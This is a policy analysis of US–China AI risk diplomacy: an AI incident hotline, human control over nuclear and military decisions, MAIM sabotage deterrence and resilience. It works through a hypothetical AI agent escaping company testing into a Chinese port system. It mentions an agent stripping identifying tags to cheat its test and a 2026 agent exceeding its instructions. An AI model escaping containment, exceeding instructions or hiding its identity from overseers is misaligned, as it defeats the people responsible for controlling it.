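Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the United States and China held the first session of their AI dialogue during the eighth round of their economic talks. Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) reports that Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's offices in New York, where American officials proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security.

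An earlier dialogue on AI risks, held in Geneva in May 2024, involved a different set of American and Chinese officials. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) lists American officials from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department, and Chinese officials from ministries including foreign affairs, science and industry. It mentions neither country's defence ministry, although Brookings says the meeting focused on military uses of AI. Brookings also calls the meeting a mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese political officials, but the presence of the Chinese science and industry ministries suggests that the contrast was less stark.

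Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results of those talks modest. The Geneva channel then lapsed when the American administration changed. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* blames the lapse mainly on how the channel was staffed. A permanent office with career officials would be more likely to outlast an election.

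Holding the new dialogue within the trade talks has one advantage, since Bessent and He meet often and can speak for their leaders. But trade officials do not command the forces that might react to an intrusion, and a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt the dialogue. Large disputes over AI chips and export controls also remained when Trump and Xi met on 19 November, as Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

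Treasury Secretary Bessent had said nine days earlier that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. After the meeting he announced a different outcome, saying both sides had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

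The Chinese account is vaguer. Xinhua reports that Xi called on the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, but it does not mention military operations or the incident channel. As of early December, neither government appears to have announced a separate November session of the dialogue or said that the channel was working. The clearest known result of the month is therefore a pledge that only the American side has described.

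### An alert from detection to reply

For example, the channel would have to work if an agent escaped during testing by an American company and broke into the scheduling system of a Chinese port that the Chinese navy also uses.

| Day | What happens | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent enters the port's system | The company's monitoring misses it |
| 3 | An alarm sounds, and engineers notice a Chinese address | They take it for normal test behaviour and let the test continue |
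| 5 | The company tells the American government | It fears lawsuits and waits, or writes to the wrong office |
| 7 | Officials agree that the incident is serious and send an alert | Agencies disagree about the threshold, or want to hide what the test was for |
| 8 | A Chinese duty officer passes the alert to the navy and the port | The officer works for a trade ministry and has no contact in the navy |
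| 9 | The port's engineers remove the agent | The alert is too vague to help them find it |
| 11 | Beijing replies | Leaders suspect a trick and say nothing |

Sending the message takes a few seconds of those eleven days. If the port's engineers find the American program on day 4, Chinese officials have until day 8 to work out for themselves why it is in a system their navy uses.

An alert is most convincing when it arrives before the victim has noticed anything, because a real attacker would ruin its own operation by sending one. Say that Chinese officials would otherwise think an accident and an attack equally likely. An innocent government manages to send an early alert 40 per cent of the time, and an attacker does so 2 per cent of the time. If one arrives, the probability of an attack falls to

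0.02 / (0.02 + 0.40) = 0.05.

An explanation is much weaker evidence of innocence if it is sent only after the victim complains. If 90 per cent of innocent governments and 60 per cent of attackers would offer one at that point, receiving it lowers the probability that the sender is an attacker only from 50 to 40 per cent.

The channel also gives silence a meaning it did not have before. When no early alert comes, the probability of an attack rises to

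0.98 / (0.98 + 0.60) = 0.62.

The channel could therefore make a government with a slow bureaucracy look guiltier. So Washington and Beijing would do better to open it with a modest promise they can keep, such as same-day notice that an investigation has begun, than with a broad one they will often break.

*The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) proposed such a channel two years before the governments agreed to one, and suggested looking to the past for a model. *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) considers the most obvious model, the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, and adds that the new channel should avoid their limitations. Round-the-clock staff and standard formats like theirs would reduce the delay on days 7 and 8, but could not reduce it on days 0 to 5, when only employees of a private company know about the incident.

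### A channel without enforcement

Erica Lonergan, who studies cyber escalation, points out that the channel and the dialogue have no means of enforcement or verification. They would not slow AI development in either country or change the balance of power between them. She concludes that they are not arms control and are more usefully judged as confidence-building measures.

By that standard, a channel is worth having if it sometimes prevents a misreading and has few drawbacks. Both governments have reasons to want one. China warned in a 2021 position paper, quoted by Lonergan, that military AI could deepen "strategic miscalculation". Lonergan adds that Beijing sees AI as a risk to the security of the Communist Party. A government worried about losing control at home wants to hear about runaway agents quickly, but it may be reluctant to tell a rival that one of its own has escaped.

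Some American critics accept the channel but worry that it could lead to limits on AI. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* supports crisis-management channels but opposes enforceable limits, arguing that other countries would use American restraint to catch up. It notes that the Washington Naval Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention also began with talk. This objection to bans has little force against a link that only carries warnings.

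Chinese commentators have a related worry about who sets the terms. One scholar, summarised in the newsletter aisafetychina, says China would not accept rules "defined unilaterally by the US". The scholar wants reciprocal reporting of safety incidents and a narrow agenda that includes crisis communication and limits on AI in nuclear command. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, notes that China had not publicly said what it wanted on the agenda, which left the United States to shape much of it.

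Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a standing forum modelled partly on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers have discussed encounters at sea since 1998. They argue that such talks last when the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in attending. The maritime talks are a mixed precedent, because Beijing cancelled them in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and they resumed only in April 2024. During that gap China also left the balloon call of 2023 unanswered. If one side suspends a forum whenever relations worsen, it is least likely to be available when it is most needed, but it can still train the people who will later have to read the alerts.

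A general-purpose channel may also be a better starting point than detailed prohibitions. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Xiao quotes Melanie Sisson, a defence researcher at Brookings, who observes that no widely accepted method exists for estimating how likely any type of AI-powered military crisis is. Negotiators who design a ban to prevent one type may therefore pick the wrong one, while a channel can carry a warning about an accident that nobody foresaw. CNAS (2026) sets a similarly limited goal, arguing that talks on military AI could at best stop the technology from setting off crises and help leaders halt a slide into conflict.

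### Rules for uncrewed ships and aircraft

The 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement relies on the judgement of captains. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, writing for the research institute CNAS in 2021, proposed adapting it to uncrewed ships and aircraft through an autonomous incidents agreement. The new agreement would aim to prevent collisions and skirmishes and to make it clearer whether a person intended what a machine did. They suggested that states could also mark autonomous systems and agree on areas those systems may not enter.

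Such an agreement would need rules precise enough to program. It might set a minimum distance from other vessels, require a drone boat to stop or turn for home if it loses contact with its operator, and oblige each navy to say whether its uncrewed vessels will return fire. A greater distance gives operators more time to intervene. Two boats that approach head-on at 20 knots each close the gap by about 20 metres every second. If an alarm sounds at 500 metres, their operators have about 24 seconds to prevent a collision, compared with more than a minute and a half at two kilometres.

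In August 2022 an Iranian ship began towing an American sail-powered drone boat in the Persian Gulf and let it go after an American warship and helicopter arrived. Days later an Iranian frigate seized two more in the Red Sea and held them overnight. Iran said it was removing hazards to shipping. Agreed markings for uncrewed vessels and rules about who may touch them would have made that excuse harder to use, though Iran might have seized the boats anyway.

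A mark could be a painted symbol, a coloured light or a radio signal. It would help a captain who needs to know whether a warning shouted to the boat ahead would reach a person. Marks might also invite attacks, because players in Lin-Greenberg's wargame were more willing to shoot down an aircraft when they expected little retaliation. A mark can also become wrong within minutes, because an operator can switch a vessel from remote control to autonomous mode without any visible change.

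Rivals can exploit predictable behaviour. If a rival's captains learn that an American drone boat always turns away at 500 metres, they can steer it wherever they like by sailing towards it. A navy could respond by having a person take over after the second or third such approach, or by complaining at an annual review. Otherwise, both navies have a fairly strong incentive to comply, because they both lose expensive equipment in a collision and neither gains a secret advantage.

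Almost none of this carries over to software agents on a network. An agent has no physical position, so there is no safe distance to measure. It can run as a thousand copies, and it may reach its target through an innocent company's computers. Unlike the crews of two ships, the two sides do not watch the same encounter. An agent on a spying mission also cannot carry an identifying mark without defeating its purpose.

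A narrower version might work for agents whose operators are willing to be identified. A company that tests hacking agents could set its network equipment to attach an identifying tag to everything the agents send out. If an agent escaped through that equipment, the victim could learn within minutes whom to call. The equipment has to add the tag because an agent trying to cheat on its test might remove a tag from its own messages. Attackers would leave the tag off or copy somebody else's, so a missing tag would prove nothing, and investigators would still have to check any tag with its supposed owner.

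### Who decides on nuclear use

In Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Asia Society called this the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached. The pledge that Bessent described two years later would be much broader, covering all major military operations.

A computer that launched missiles by itself would clearly breach the Lima sentence, but other cases are less clear. The sentence covers only the decision, whereas the US Nuclear Posture Review of 2022 promised to keep a person involved in all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision, which includes the warning and the advice as well as the order. If software rated an attack as 97 per cent certain and recommended a launch, and the president agreed in two minutes, a human would have made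 the decision. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that existing AI could amplify people's mental blind spots, speed up escalation and overload leaders with information during a crisis, and a promise of human control does not address these dangers.

A rival could not detect a breach either, because the connection between a sensor and a launcher consists of wiring and code inside secure buildings. Horowitz and Scharre also proposed that states keep nuclear weapons off uncrewed vehicles. Compliance with that rule would be easier to observe, but Russia seems unlikely to agree because it would have to give up Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone it has spent years developing.

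Most leaders have a strong incentive to keep the Lima promise, since few want a machine to take the decision to use nuclear weapons from them. The exception is a government that expects an enemy to kill its leaders first, a fear that led the Soviet Union to build Perimeter. China's secrecy about its launch procedures makes it hard for Americans to judge how much that fear influences Beijing. Officers from both countries could describe in general terms who must approve a launch, without revealing codes or locations, though such a description could be false.

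"Major military operations" is a much looser phrase. It presumably includes an invasion and excludes a ship's gun firing at an incoming missile. It leaves unclear whether a person has to approve each strike in a campaign or only the campaign as a whole. A general who approves 500 computer-selected targets in an afternoon is involved in some sense, but has less than a minute to consider each one.

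Like a published rule on who approves intrusions, a pledge of human control removes an excuse, because a government that has made the pledge cannot blame its AI for an attack without admitting a breach. But the pledge may also discourage a government from using the incident channel when its agent really has malfunctioned, since sending a warning would mean admitting a breach. American aviation regulators faced a similar conflict and waive penalties for most accidental violations if the pilot reports them within ten days. Washington and Beijing could likewise agree not to treat a prompt alert as an admission of a breach.

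### Attacks on nuclear command and power grids

Tianjiao Jiang, the Fudan scholar who proposed a military hotline for AI incidents, and Sisson have also suggested limits on AI attacks against nuclear command systems and critical infrastructure. The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* lists proposals to put nuclear systems off limits and to require human control over cyberattacks with serious consequences.

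Of these, the ban on attacking nuclear command systems addresses the greater danger, but its scope is hard to define. China's Rocket Force operates both nuclear and conventional missiles, so one network may serve both. A broad ban would protect the network that directs conventional missiles at American ships, which Washington would be unlikely to accept. A narrow ban would require each government to name its purely nuclear networks, and that list would help the other government's spies.

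The victim might discover an intrusion, but it would struggle to prove that an AI agent chose the target without a person's approval. Violations would be easier to judge under a ban on all intrusions into nuclear command, by people or AI, than under a ban on autonomous ones. But the broader ban would also outlaw some of the spying that each government relies on to learn about the other's nuclear forces.

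Whether a state keeps such a ban depends on how close it thinks war is. Imagine that secret access to the rival's command network would be worth 200 in a war, that the rival has a 30 per cent chance of finding it, and that discovery would cost 20. The expected cost is

0.3 × 20 = 6,

so cheating pays once leaders put the chance of war above 6/200, or 3 per cent. In a calm year, with the chance at 1 per cent, they comply. In a crisis that raises it to 10 per cent, they have reason to cheat, even though the rival is then most likely to mistake the intrusion for the start of a disarming attack. More than 80 per cent of the teams that held an exploit in Schneider and colleagues' wargame used it once the crisis had deepened.

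Until recently, the slowness of cyber operations would have helped such a ban work. If breaking into a guarded network takes months, a state that stays out in peacetime cannot get in quickly when a crisis begins. AI agents that could find a way in within hours would remove that protection, and the ban would depend on states holding back during the crisis.

Power grids, hospitals and ports are easier to recognise, and governments have already made a promise about them. In July 2015, a UN expert group that included American, Chinese and Russian members agreed that states should not knowingly damage critical infrastructure that serves the public, and the General Assembly called on all states to follow the group's report. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.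 The shared rule and the visible damage did not prevent the attack, because Russia expected to gain from it and face little punishment.

Governments would give up less by requiring a person to approve such attacks, and they might agree to this out of self-interest, since few want their own software to black out a city by mistake. But the rule would probably allow very brief reviews, like the two to ten minutes that operators in the 2025 espionage campaign took before approving break-ins. Advance approval by a senior official, which Kraprayoon and colleagues recommend for high-risk operations, would be a more meaningful check.

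### Summits and the United Nations

Support from the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, has declined over three international summits on responsible military AI. Both endorsed a general call to action at The Hague in 2023. The United States accepted a more detailed document in Seoul the next year, but China did not. In February 2026, in A Coruña, Spain, neither signed a declaration that 35 of the 85 countries present supported. The declaration affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and called for clear chains of command, risk assessments and testing. Support fell as the texts became more specific, although strained relations between the United States and its European allies also made some governments hesitate.

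The UN General Assembly voted 159 to 2 in December 2024 to study how military AI affects peace and security, with Russia and North Korea opposed. A year later it adopted what the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) describes as the first UN resolution on AI in nuclear command and control. The United States and Russia voted against it. Neither resolution is binding. The votes show that most governments would welcome limits, but the United States and Russia, which own nearly all nuclear weapons, would have to carry them out.

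The UN's most practical contribution is a directory of cyber contacts that opened in May 2024. More than 100 governments have named a diplomat, a technical specialist or both for others to contact during an incident, and the UN sends test messages to check that someone replies. The directory mainly helps countries without a hotline of their own, since a ministry that sees suspicious traffic from abroad can at least find the right person to ask. Companies cannot use it, so if OpenAI had wanted to warn Australia through the directory in 2026, it would first have had to tell the American government what its agent had done.

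## Sabotage threats, agreed penalties and resilience

Some measures don't need a rival's consent, unlike contact directories and pledges of human control, which only help if the rival honours them. A government can threaten to sabotage the rival's most dangerous projects, disrupt its hackers before they attack, agree on penalties with allies in advance, or prepare its own networks and power supplies to recover quickly.

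### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a great power would sabotage a rival's attempt to build superintelligence before it succeeded, because whoever controlled such a system might dominate every other state. Superintelligence here means AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. If governments expect such sabotage from one another, none can count on a bid for dominance succeeding. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack and survive the retaliation.

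The sabotage would escalate in steps:

1. Spies find out where the project's computers are and how far the work has got.
2. Hackers or recruited employees secretly degrade the work, for instance by tampering with training data so that the finished model performs badly.
3. Open cyberattacks disable a data centre's cooling or the power stations that supply it.
4. Missiles or saboteurs destroy the data centres.

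For this to work, rivals must be able to see each other's projects, recognise what would provoke an attack, carry one out, and keep any retaliation small. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, think the main conditions hold. The largest data centres are hard to put underground because of their size and heat, and security at most AI companies is too weak to keep out a capable state. The trigger would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research and development entirely on their own. To limit retaliation, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest building data centres far from cities and making the steps of escalation clear in advance, so that the loss of a project would not look like the start of a wider war.

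### Would the threat stop a race?

Researchers at RAND have made some of the strongest objections. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. In an earlier critique, Mazarr and two colleagues argued that the threat of sabotage gives a racing state little reason to stop, because abandoning a project would leave it about as badly off as having the project sabotaged.

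A simple calculation shows how much depends on that last point. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, lay out the usual view of the race as a table of payoffs. A state gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if nobody races, 2 if both sides do and 0 if only its rival does. They intend the numbers only as a ranking, but suppose they are real amounts. The rival does not race, but its sabotage succeeds with probability *s*. A sabotaged state falls back to 3, minus any further damage *c*. Racing then pays as long as

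(1 − *s*) × 4 + *s* × (3 − *c*) > 3, which is the same as *s* < 1/(1 + *c*).

If being sabotaged is no worse than stopping would have been, *c* is zero and racing is the better choice unless sabotage is certain to succeed. If *c* is 3, the threat of sabotage deters racing when the chance of success is above 25 per cent.

Hendrycks and Khoja would tie the threat to especially risky methods such as recursion. This makes *c* larger, because a state that complied could keep the rest of its AI industry, while one that refused might lose whole data centres. They add that even a threat that failed to deter the state would slow the project, because the state would have to spend money protecting it.

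Critics also doubt that anyone could recognise the trigger in time. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute warns that a recursion might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections range from months to years, and that deterrence can work without a precise line. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattack on its power grid would bring nuclear retaliation, and nobody has tested it. But both sides would notice a national blackout, whereas a recursion would happen inside a building that might look from outside like one serving ordinary customers. A recursion may also have no clear starting point. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that AI coding agents already have a crucial role in building AI.

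Poor information is most dangerous when leaders think the stakes are enormous. In the earlier calculation, *p* is the chance that the rival is about to achieve dominance, *a* is what a state loses by attacking the rival's project, and *b* is what it loses by letting the project succeed. With *a* at 20 and *b* at 100, the limit on *p* was 20 per cent. If leaders believe that superintelligence would leave them helpless and put *b* at 1,000, the limit falls to 2 per cent, and no intelligence agency can reliably tell a 1 per cent chance from a 3 per cent one.

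The disagreement therefore depends largely on how suddenly superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr expects it to come in many small steps and at different times in different fields, so that no single moment would justify a war. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy doubt that China or the United States could gain a decisive lead, since their AI systems are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that automated research could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one.

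Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. But they think one might take the risk, as the United States did over Cuba in 1962, if the rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. On that view, a threat of sabotage is least believable early on, when sabotage would be easiest, and most believable once a crisis has begun.

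### A threat that relies on deniable acts

The early steps of MAIM are the kind of sub-threshold operations that hotlines, notifications and agreed limits are supposed to restrain. Hendrycks and colleagues favour covert sabotage partly because it leaves few signs. Hendrycks and Khoja say the risk of sabotage can deter even if nobody can identify the saboteur.

Secrecy protects the saboteur from retaliation, but it also obscures the warning. Imagine that a company's managers see a 10 per cent chance that a rival has tampered with a training run. Sabotaged runs always disappoint, and so do 30 per cent of untouched ones. After a disappointing run, the probability of sabotage is

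0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 0.27,

so they will probably look for a bug and start again. If both governments have announced that they sabotage dangerous projects, the managers might start at 50 per cent, and the same result would take them to 77 per cent. Announcing the policy makes the threat clearer, but it also makes ordinary engineering failures look like attacks.

The policy would also undermine the US–Chinese AI incident channel. A government that deliberately sent agents into its rival's laboratories would have to decide which intrusions to report, and the rival would have good reason to doubt any report of an accident. Attacks on power stations would break the 2015 UN commitment not to attack critical infrastructure. Generous and colleagues point out that nobody knows how much an attack on AI infrastructure would escalate a conflict, or whether AI companies and their scientists would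 be lawful targets in a war. If the data centre also ran military planning software, its owner might see the attack as preparation for an invasion.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond that intelligence services will spy on rival projects and prepare to disrupt them regardless, so it is better to set expectations about when they will act. They hope that inspections and verified chip locations will eventually supplement sabotage. This is a fair reason to discuss limits, but a weaker reason to enforce them through sabotage. Each successful operation would give the victim a reason to hide its next project, and MAIM depends on rivals being able to see each other's projects.

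### Persistent engagement

The United States runs a milder version of this policy against foreign hackers. In 2018 it adopted persistent engagement, under which US Cyber Command operates continuously against opponents' networks instead of waiting to retaliate. During the congressional elections that November, Cyber Command cut off internet access at the Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg that ran fake American accounts on social media. According to Hurel and Mott, Emily Goldman, a strategist at the National Security Agency, said in 2025 that the aim was to constrain opponents' options "before they act".

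Fischerkeller and Harknett think rivals learn the limits of their "agreed competition" through repeated contact. A state might break into a ministry's email and find that the victim only removes the intruder's software. If it breaks into a power company's control system, the victim might expel its diplomats and disable its servers. After enough such exchanges, each side can predict what the other will tolerate, even though they have signed no treaty and admitted nothing.

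In practice, such limits can be loose. In February 2024 American agencies warned that the Chinese group Volt Typhoon had broken into communications, energy, transport and water networks, apparently to prepare for sabotage in a future conflict. It had kept access to some of them for at least five years, roughly as long as persistent engagement had existed. The United States has reportedly placed similar tools in Russia's power grid. Perhaps these rivals have learned that they can prepare such attacks as long as they do not carry them out. That limit would be worth having, but it would be most likely to fail in a crisis. Hurel and Mott conclude that persistent engagement can create friction and some tacit understanding, but does not decisively deter future operations.

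AI could make it harder for rivals to learn each other's limits. If a defender discovers and responds to four intrusions a year, and a rival needs to see a dozen responses to recognise a pattern, learning it takes three years. If AI changes the attackers' methods and choice of targets every six months, each kind of operation draws only two responses. AI agents could make these exchanges far more frequent, but software would handle most of them, and the officials who set policy might not notice. An agent that exceeds its instructions, as OpenAI's did in 2026, also gives a false impression of what its owner considers acceptable. Generous and colleagues warn that AI-enabled operations could skip steps on the escalation ladder and turn a minor crisis into a major war.

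Limits on effects should last longer than limits on methods. A rule against killing people means the same thing whether a person or an AI agent writes the code. Rivals could learn such a limit from past cases and apply it to new tools. But they cannot safely learn the limit for nuclear command networks by trial and error, because the first serious mistake might start a war.

### Penalties settled in advance

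Governments that wait for an attack before discussing penalties lose weeks arguing about evidence and wording. *Gray Zone Attacks Against U.S. Allies and Partners*, Diaz's July 2026 crisis playbook for the Council on Foreign Relations, recommends deciding before an attack how sure a government must be to take each kind of action. It covers physical attacks such as arson, cable-cutting and drone flights, but not cyberattacks that do no physical damage.

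| Option | What the government does | Confidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Gathers intelligence and waits | Low to medium |
| Contain | Protects likely targets and disrupts proxies, without publicly naming a culprit | Medium |
| Deter and respond | Names the attacker with allies, imposes sanctions, expels intelligence officers | High, but short of legal proof |
| Transform | Imposes comprehensive sanctions, dismantles the proxy network, reorganises alliances | Very high |

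Diaz's model is the response to the Salisbury poisoning of March 2018, when Russian agents used the nerve agent Novichok against Sergei Skripal, a former double agent, and his daughter. Britain blamed Russia little more than a week later, and within weeks more than 25 countries had expelled Russian officials without any formal NATO or EU procedure. But few states could have made Novichok, and a broken cable offers no comparable clue. It is also doubtful that the expulsions had a lasting effect. Diaz cites a count of 151 confirmed Russian-directed sabotage incidents in Europe between February 2022 and February 2026.

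Announcing a threshold can work better when the response is simple. In 2022, civilian drones from China repeatedly flew over Kinmen, a group of Taiwanese islands near the Chinese coast. Taiwan shot one down on 1 September. Diaz reports that the flights then largely stopped, although China escalated to military-grade drones in 2026.

Diaz also argues that the *Newnew Polar Bear* got away after the Balticconnector was damaged in 2023 because governments had enough ships but no agreed response. This is a good reason to agree in advance who may stop and inspect a suspect vessel. Diaz also claims that demanding legal-standard proof allowed Russia to make cable sabotage seem normal, but evidence that several of the breaks were accidents weakens this claim. An inspection does little harm if the crew turns out to be innocent, whereas sanctions on the wrong state are harder to undo. Diaz's own advice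 to prefer reversible responses also favours inspections over sanctions.

Precise commitments leave allies less room for judgement. Hurel and Mott note that ambiguity preserves the freedom to de-escalate but makes it harder to signal a threat credibly. A published rule that any attack on a power grid brings specified sanctions would invite attacks just short of the definition, and would force allies either to punish a doubtful case or to show that they had been bluffing. They could instead agree privately on a minimum response and on who decides, and say publicly only that they will act together. Rivals would learn how serious the allies were from the speed of their first few responses. Naming an attacker also has less effect the more often governments do it, so Hurel and Mott recommend campaigns tailored to each rival, using diplomatic and economic measures alongside cyber operations.

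The voting rule may matter more than the size of the penalty. Take ten allies, each with an independent 90 per cent chance of supporting a particular accusation. All ten agree only

0.9¹⁰ = 35 per cent of the time,

but at least seven agree about 99 per cent of the time. If an attack is worth 10 to the attacker, a penalty of 20 that needs unanimity costs it 7 on average, too little to deter. A penalty of 14 that any seven allies can impose costs it nearly 14. Real allies influence one another, so the gap would be smaller, but it helps explain why the Salisbury response could move so fast without a formal vote. These figures also assume that the allies always identify the attacker. If they succeed only half the time, even the seven-ally penalty averages about 7, and the attack pays again.

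### Resilience without a culprit

Defenders can also reduce what an attack achieves. Deterrence by denial discourages attackers by making success unlikely or not worth the effort. For a power company, that means having spare equipment, crews who can make repairs quickly, and staff who know how to run the system by hand.

If an attack destroyed transformers and cut off a region's power for 60 days, at a cost of €2 million a day, the loss would be €120 million. One such outage every ten years would cost an average of €12 million a year. With spare transformers and trained crews, the outage would last three days and cost €6 million, or €0.6 million a year. The preparations are therefore worth up to €11.4 million a year, whether the cause is a foreign army, a criminal, an escaped AI agent or a storm.

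A shorter outage also changes the attacker's calculation. If the operation costs €10 million and the government behind it values each euro of damage at 20 cents, the long outage is worth €24 million to it and the short one only €1.2 million. The government therefore has no reason to attack if the outage will be short, even if it is certain that nobody will trace the operation.

After the December 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid, engineers restored power within hours by driving to the substations and switching it back on by hand. Companies can also prepare for attacks by keeping offline copies of essential records. Maersk, a Danish shipping company, had such a copy only by chance. The NotPetya malware wiped out the records that controlled access to Maersk's network, except for a copy in Ghana that a power cut had taken offline. Maersk rebuilt its network from that copy.

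Several researchers would apply the same idea to AI itself. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, while the United States hides, disperses and protects its own AI facilities. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, would draw on the Cold War practices that stabilised the nuclear rivalry, and would also make the AI industry more resilient. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, makes the economic argument that AI's value to a country depends on what remains after accidents, misuse and disruption.

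These plans conflict with MAIM, which depends on AI projects staying vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a rival could see heavy protection as a drastic escalation. If superintelligence would arrive suddenly and give its owner control over everyone else, a protected project would frighten other governments and might tempt them to attack before the protection was complete. If progress is gradual, protection has the same calming effect as hiding missiles on submarines. Mazarr finds that neither government has so far behaved as if it expects a sudden decisive moment, which favours resilience for now.

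Resilience alone can leave attackers free to keep trying, as Hurel and Mott point out. AI makes this worse by making attempts cheaper. If agents cut the cost of the operation above from €10 million to €500,000, even the three-day outage, worth €1.2 million to the attacker, becomes profitable. A small expected penalty, anything over €700,000, would make the attack unprofitable again, but the victim has to know whom to punish.

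Spare equipment also gives less protection if it shares a weakness with what it replaces. If two control systems each have an independent 10 per cent chance of failing in an attack, both will fail in 1 per cent of attacks. If the failures come from a fault in software that both systems run, both will fail in 10 per cent of attacks.

Resilience measures cannot undo some losses. Backups do not reverse the theft of a list of intelligence officers or an AI model, and repair crews cannot help passengers on an aircraft after a fire bomb ignites in its hold. Recovery can also be too slow. A power company that restores supply within three days has done well, but if a missile-warning network goes dark for 20 minutes, a president may have to decide without it.
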